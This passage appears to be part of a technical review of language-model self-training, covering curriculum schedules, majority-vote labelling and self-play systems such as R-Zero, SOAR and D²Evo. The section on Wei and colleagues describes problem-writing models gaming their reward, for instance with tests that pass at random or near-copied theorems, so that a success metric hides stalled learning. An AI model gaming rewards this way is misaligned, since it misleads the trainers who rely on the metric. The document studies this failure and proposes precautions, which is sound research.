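Starting with small puzzles may help because it leads to fewer labeling errors. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, the untrained model approved 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the incorrect. If those rates hold at every puzzle size, about 67% of the solutions it approves will be correct on puzzles with two or three people, but only 36% on those with four or five. One round of training on the small puzzles raised its accuracy on the larger ones from 31.0% to 45.4%, which would raise that 36% to about 51%.

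But cleaner labels can't be the whole explanation, because starting small helped at least as much when all the judgments were correct. When the second-stage judgments were correct, it also made no difference whether the model or the program judged the small puzzles in the first stage. Accuracy was 53.3% either way.

The increase in puzzle size may not explain much of the gain either. A second round on puzzles with two or three people gave 43.3%, and a third round gave 44.1%, close to the 44.8% from moving up to larger puzzles. These differences are smaller than the variation of about two points between test runs. When the second round used correct judgments, repeating the small puzzles gave 53.2%, almost the same as moving up to larger ones.

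The staged schedule had two rounds and the mixed schedule had one, so much of the staged schedule's advantage may come from letting an improved model judge new solutions and train again. A fairer comparison would give both schedules two rounds.

The approval threshold also affected accuracy about as much as the schedule did. Across four thresholds, mixed training scored between 36.9% and 41.1%, and staged training scored between 40.1% and 44.8%. The table uses the best result for each schedule.

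### Weak starting models

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, found that majority-vote rewards can make a weak model much worse. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.2% to 73.6% on a 500-problem MATH test, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model fell from 23.4% to zero. Early in training, the smaller model's attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the vote could not select one.

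The small model did best when trained on MATH levels 1 and 2, got worse as harder levels were added, and had nearly collapsed by the time the set included level 4. If the wider ranges contained more problems, the model also trained for more updates, which may have contributed to the decline.

Starting accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would collapse. A 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% on the same test, yet majority-vote training raised it to 53.6%. It could already solve 55% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, so its low score on MATH was probably due more to how it wrote its answers than to what it could solve.

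Roy and colleagues propose CuMa, which goes through five difficulty levels in order and adds generated practice problems at each level. It also skips any problem on which no two of the model's eight answers agree. Without this rule, one of the eight answers would arbitrarily become the label. Under group relative scoring, that answer would get a score of √7, or about 2.6, and the other seven would get negative scores.

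Two matching answers out of eight are weak evidence. If a model guesses at random among 20 possible answers, at least two of its eight guesses will match about 80% of the time, or about 25% of the time with 100 possible answers. The rule therefore removes only the most scattered votes.

With CuMa, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% on the MATH test, close to the 33.8% it reached when trained on correct answers. The three larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, gained less than one point over ordinary majority-vote training. CuMa therefore helped mainly by preventing the smallest model from collapsing.

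It is hard to tell how much of that came from raising difficulty gradually. Roy and colleagues appear to have removed the parts of the method one after another. The score fell to 30.7% without the skipping rule, then to 24.5% when the generated problems were also removed, and to 20.1% when the difficulty order was removed too. If so, the order added 4.4 points, less than the generated problems did. But removing all three parts should leave ordinary majority-vote training, which scored zero rather than 20.1% in the main comparison.

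Another option is to change how the model trains on problems with weak agreement. Moradi and Mudur (2026), in *DiSCTT*, re-sort the pool at regular intervals. They use supervised training on the majority solutions for problems with strong agreement and reinforcement learning for the rest. The reward still requires a match with the majority answer, so the labels for the uncertain problems are no better.

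### Separating step size from difficulty and training time

None of these comparisons changes step size alone. Keeping only the easiest third of DAPO made the problems easier and the pool smaller. Splitting EasyRL or the logic puzzles into rounds changed the order of the problems and gave the model fresh labels. The extra rounds of EasyRL also added training.

A cleaner experiment would fix the starting model, the final difficulty, the number of updates and the number of times the model relabels its problems. With ten relabellings, for example, one schedule could raise the difficulty by one level each time, while another raised it by two levels every second time and kept it the same in between. Both schedules would then cover the same range of difficulty with equally fresh labels.

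The runs would also need to be long, because a short trial could make an unsafe schedule look safe. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, training on MATH looked successful for two full passes before it collapsed.

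## Systems that write their own harder problems

The experiments with fixed pools used harder problems that people had already collected, but a language model can also write them. In most systems that do this, one model (the writer) produces problems, another (the solver) attempts them, and the writer is rewarded most when the problems are moderately hard for the solver. The difficulty increment then depends on how the writer adapts as the solver improves, rather than being set by a person.

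### One round of R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one pretrained model and no problem set. Each round has four stages.

1. The writer trains for five updates while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new problem ten times. If a share *f* of the answers match the most common one, the writer's reward is 1 − 2|*f* − ½|, which is 1 when half of the answers match and 0 when all of them do.
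2. The writer produces 8,000 problems, and the solver answers each one ten times. A filter keeps the problems where three to seven answers match the most common one.
3. The most common answer becomes the label.
4. The solver trains on these labels for 15 updates, and the next round begins.

The writer also pays a penalty for repetition, equal to the share of its batch that has similar wording.

The target of one half comes from the argument that a 50% pass rate is the most informative. But the reward measures agreement among the solver's answers, so the writer earns full reward even when half of those answers share the same mistake. It can also earn full reward for a badly worded problem with no definite answer.

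R-Zero's filter also discards the labels most likely to be correct, because it drops any problem on which eight or more of ten answers agree. By contrast, Lee and colleagues kept only the multiplication answers with strong agreement. Without a checker, a trainer has to balance reliable labels against problems that the solver can still learn from.

Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven mathematics test sets from 42.6% to 49.9%. Problems from an untrained problem-writing model raised it only to 45.0%, so training the problem-writing model accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it accounted for about a third. Removing the difficulty filter lowered the smaller model's score by 1.7 points, and removing the repetition penalty lowered it by 3.3, so variety in the problems mattered at least as much as difficulty.

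### Label accuracy over longer runs

To estimate label accuracy, Huang, Yu and colleagues took 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The estimate fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%.

The same test gives a rough measure of how much harder the problems got each round. The solver from the first round got 59% of the first set right, 53% of the second and 47% of the third, a drop of about six points each time. The steps were less even for the untrained model, which scored slightly higher on the second set than on the first.

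A second count, of 500 problems judged by Gemini, gave lower figures. The table shows these alongside average mathematics scores from four-round runs, all as percentages.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters: labels | Score | 1.7 billion: labels | Score | 4 billion: labels | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | – | 16.8 | – | 32.7 | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 70.6 | 27.4 | 69.4 | 39.2 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
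| 2 | 53.4 | 27.2 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 25.1 | 52.2 | 37.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 25.2 | 45.2 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 46.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models go more rounds before their scores start to fall, since the smallest peaked after one round and the largest after three. But the smallest model's first two scores differ by only 0.2 points, so the exact timing of its peak means little.

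Label accuracy was almost the same for all three model sizes because the writer adapts to its solver, giving larger solvers harder problems. Label accuracy alone therefore can't explain when the decline begins. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost about two points in a round with 52.2% correct labels, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly in a round with 48.8%. The paper suggests that a loss of variety and the amplification of the model's own biases also contribute.

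### The same decline with images

*VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same reward and filter as R-Zero for questions about unlabelled images. Over three rounds of questions about the same 200 images, estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 65% and then to 61%, while the solver's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44.0% to 45.5% and then to 49.0%. Difficulty rose in smaller steps than in R-Zero. The first-round solver scored 44.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% on the three sets, falling about two points per round.

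Scores on outside tests also rose, but about 44% of the 3-billion-parameter model's total gain across seven test sets came from one yes-or-no test of visual hallucination. Its score on that test rose from 32.8% to 90.5%. Guessing would give roughly 50%, so the low starting score may have been partly due to how the model wrote its answers.

### Why learning can continue as labels get worse

Each label accuracy figure is measured on a new and harder set of problems, so the share of correct labels can fall even as the solver improves on every individual problem, as in VisPlay.

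R-Zero's filter keeps only problems where several answers already match the label, so training on a wrong label will usually reinforce a mistake. In EasyRL, by contrast, a wrong label may have done no harm when none of the model's attempts matched it.

If each correct label helps as much as each wrong one hurts, 100 labels at 79% accuracy have the net effect of 58 correct ones. At 63%, the net effect would be 26, and below 50% training would do more harm than good. Yet R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved slightly in the round where 48.8% of labels were correct by Gemini's count. GPT-4o's figure for that round was 63%, so Gemini's may be too low.

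Another possibility is that wrong labels hurt training less than correct ones help. Correct solutions to different problems often share methods, so reinforcing one can help with others. Unrelated mistakes have less in common, and their effects may partly cancel out. This no longer holds if the solver makes the same mistake on many problems, and in the extreme case it ends up giving the same stock answer to every problem.

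### Checking answers by running code

In Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025), one model writes and solves small Python tasks. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), the solver has to find a program's output, an input or the program itself, and the system checks the answer by running the code. Because the labels come from running code rather than from a majority vote, their accuracy doesn't fall as the tasks get harder.

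If the solver succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, the writer's reward is 1 − *s*, with no credit when *s* is 0 or 1. This appears to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but a small sample can't distinguish those from tasks that are completely impossible. With eight attempts and a true pass rate of *p*, the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

which is highest when *p* is about 26%. The writer's best target is therefore harder than a 50% pass rate.

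The difficulty reward may add little. *CompassPlay* compared it with training only the solving role, using a 7-billion-parameter coding model. On coding tests, average accuracy was 56.9% with the reward and 55.0% without it. On mathematics tests, it was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The version without the reward ran only once.

*CompassPlay* instead rewards tasks that would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on 32 solved mathematics problems. This reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. Two tasks with the same pass rate can therefore differ in how much they improve the solver, although the 32 problems also gave the method outside information about what to learn.

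### Human examples and measured progress

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds human questions to R-Zero's loop. The paper argues that systems without such guidance reinforce their own biases and produce increasingly similar problems. Its system, R-Few, puts up to five human examples in the problem writer's prompt. The solver trains on both human and generated problems, chosen from those with an estimated pass rate of 30% to 70%.

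With an 8-billion-parameter model, R-Zero averaged 53.7% on nine mathematics and general reasoning tests. R-Few reached 55.1% using about 2,300 human questions and 56.7% using about 11,600. A model trained on the full set of 232,000 scored 56.0%. R-Few's solver also learns directly from the human questions, so these scores don't show how much those questions improved the writer.

SOAR, introduced in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026), rewards the writer for how much its problems help the solver. The study began with competition problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed on all 128 attempts. The writer is not shown these problems. It produces sets of 64 questions with its own answers, and copies of the solver train on each set for ten updates. The writer's reward is the copies' average gain in accuracy on a sample of the hard problems.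 When recent gains average more than one percentage point, an improved solver becomes the new starting point.

This reward has no target pass rate. If simple exercises help the solver with hard problems, the writer earns more by producing simple exercises.

After training directly on hard problems from MATH, the model solved 9.6% of the held-out hard problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's questions raised this by 9.3 points, while using four times as many attempts per problem in direct training raised it by only 2.8. The model could probably solve some of the problems occasionally from the start, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail 128 attempts in a row about 28% of the time.

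Sundaram and colleagues also trained three writers with a reward for moderate difficulty. Questions from one of the three led to little or no progress on the hard problems. By one measure, 128 questions from these writers contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's trained writers and 35 for the untrained model.

SOAR's useful questions often had wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 32.8% of the solutions to these questions fully correct, compared with 55% for the less useful questions from the moderate-difficulty writers. Variety and clear wording can evidently matter more than correct labels when a model is stuck. But the solver also trained on real problems with correct answers, so the result doesn't show that it could keep learning from mostly wrong labels alone.

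Measuring progress this way takes a lot of compute. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented SOAR for coding, each update to the writer required 16 separate training runs. Twenty updates took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay*'s own method took 95.

### Meeting the target by changing one parameter

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that a capable problem-writing model can keep the solver at its target success rate without teaching it anything new. For example, it could write only long multiplication problems and adjust the length of the numbers.

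For example, suppose the solver gets each digit of an answer right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will get a 13-digit answer right about 25% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, the writer can restore the 25% success rate with 27-digit answers, and at 99% with 138-digit answers. The solver learns at first, but only about multiplication. Once it can't improve further, the writer keeps the length the same. The success rate stays at about 25%, so a trainer watching only that number wouldn't see that learning had stopped.

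The writer could also chain problems together and lengthen the chain as the solver improves, without covering any new skills.

A checker doesn't prevent this, because every answer can be correct. A writer that also controls the checker has an even simpler way to keep the success rate on target. Wei and colleagues describe a software test that passes at random with the desired probability, whatever the solver does.

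A repetition penalty helps against only some versions of this strategy. R-Zero's penalty compares wording within a batch, so it would probably penalize a hundred multiplication problems written from one template, but it could miss a hundred word problems that set the same calculation in different stories.

The argument is theoretical, but the loss of variety among SOAR's moderate-difficulty writers is consistent with it. Writers can exploit other rewards too. In a theorem-proving experiment, *CompassPlay* showed the writer a solved theorem and rewarded it for new theorems whose proofs would affect the solver similarly. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies. With a difficulty reward, the figure was below 1%. Multiplying the similarity reward by a novelty score suppressed the copying.

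Wei and colleagues propose three precautions:

- Base the writer's problems on large and varied real-world data, such as software projects or documents.
- Keep the writer close to its original instructions, and stop before it has time to discover and exploit a narrow strategy.
- Don't use this kind of training to improve natural language without continued exposure to current human language.

Their own system follows the first precaution by having a 32-billion-parameter model insert bugs into real software projects and then repair them. The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Just asking it for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, and asking it to remove substantial code or undo past changes worked better.

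Rewarding bugs according to the solver's success rate had almost the same effect as rewarding any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that the writer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from one noisy number. A writer that learns little from the difficulty reward is less likely to exploit it, but the reward also does little to control the step size.

### Measuring and correcting difficulty drift

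*D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a fixed set of problems becomes too easy. It classified 3,180 real mathematics problems by how often the current solver failed them, and counted a problem as medium if the solver failed it 40% to 80% of the time.

| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1,087 | 1,039 | 1,054 |
| After round 1 | 1,659 | 645 | 876 |
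| After round 2 | 1,992 | 525 | 663 |
| After round 3 | 2,276 | 408 | 496 |

The number of medium problems fell by 38% in the first round and by 61% over three rounds. A fixed set would therefore soon contain many problems that are too easy, even though some of the hard ones have become solvable.

D²Evo corrects for this by measuring every problem's difficulty again at the start of each round. It gives the writer the current medium-difficulty problems as examples, intended to guide it toward new problems of similar difficulty. The solver trains on both the examples and the new problems.

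D²Evo raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics test sets from 47.2% to 52.5%, 53.9% and 55.3% over three rounds. When Zhang and colleagues reran R-Zero on the same model, it scored 51.9%, 51.3% and 50.4%. D²Evo also had real labelled problems, so difficulty tracking can't explain the whole difference. In a more direct test, replacing the medium-difficulty examples with randomly chosen ones lowered the final average by 2.2 points for this model and 2.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

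Sharing weights between the problem writer and the solver hurt R-Zero but helped D²Evo. In R-Zero, it lowered label accuracy in the third round from 48.8% to 32.6%, and test scores fell too. In D²Evo, it raised the final averages by 1.4 and 2.2 points. D²Evo uses real problems and outside label checks, which may have protected it from reinforcing its own mistakes.

D²Evo's later problems were harder for the untrained model, but their labels agreed more often with GPT-5.2's answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, agreement rose from 64.5% in the first round to 76.5% in the third. Zhang and colleagues labeled every round's problems with the final solver, so the rise suggests that the writer produced clearer problems over time but doesn't show how accurate the labels were when training used them. GPT-5.2 also checked the majority-vote labels during training. The results therefore don't show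 that a solver working alone could keep its labels accurate as difficulty rises.
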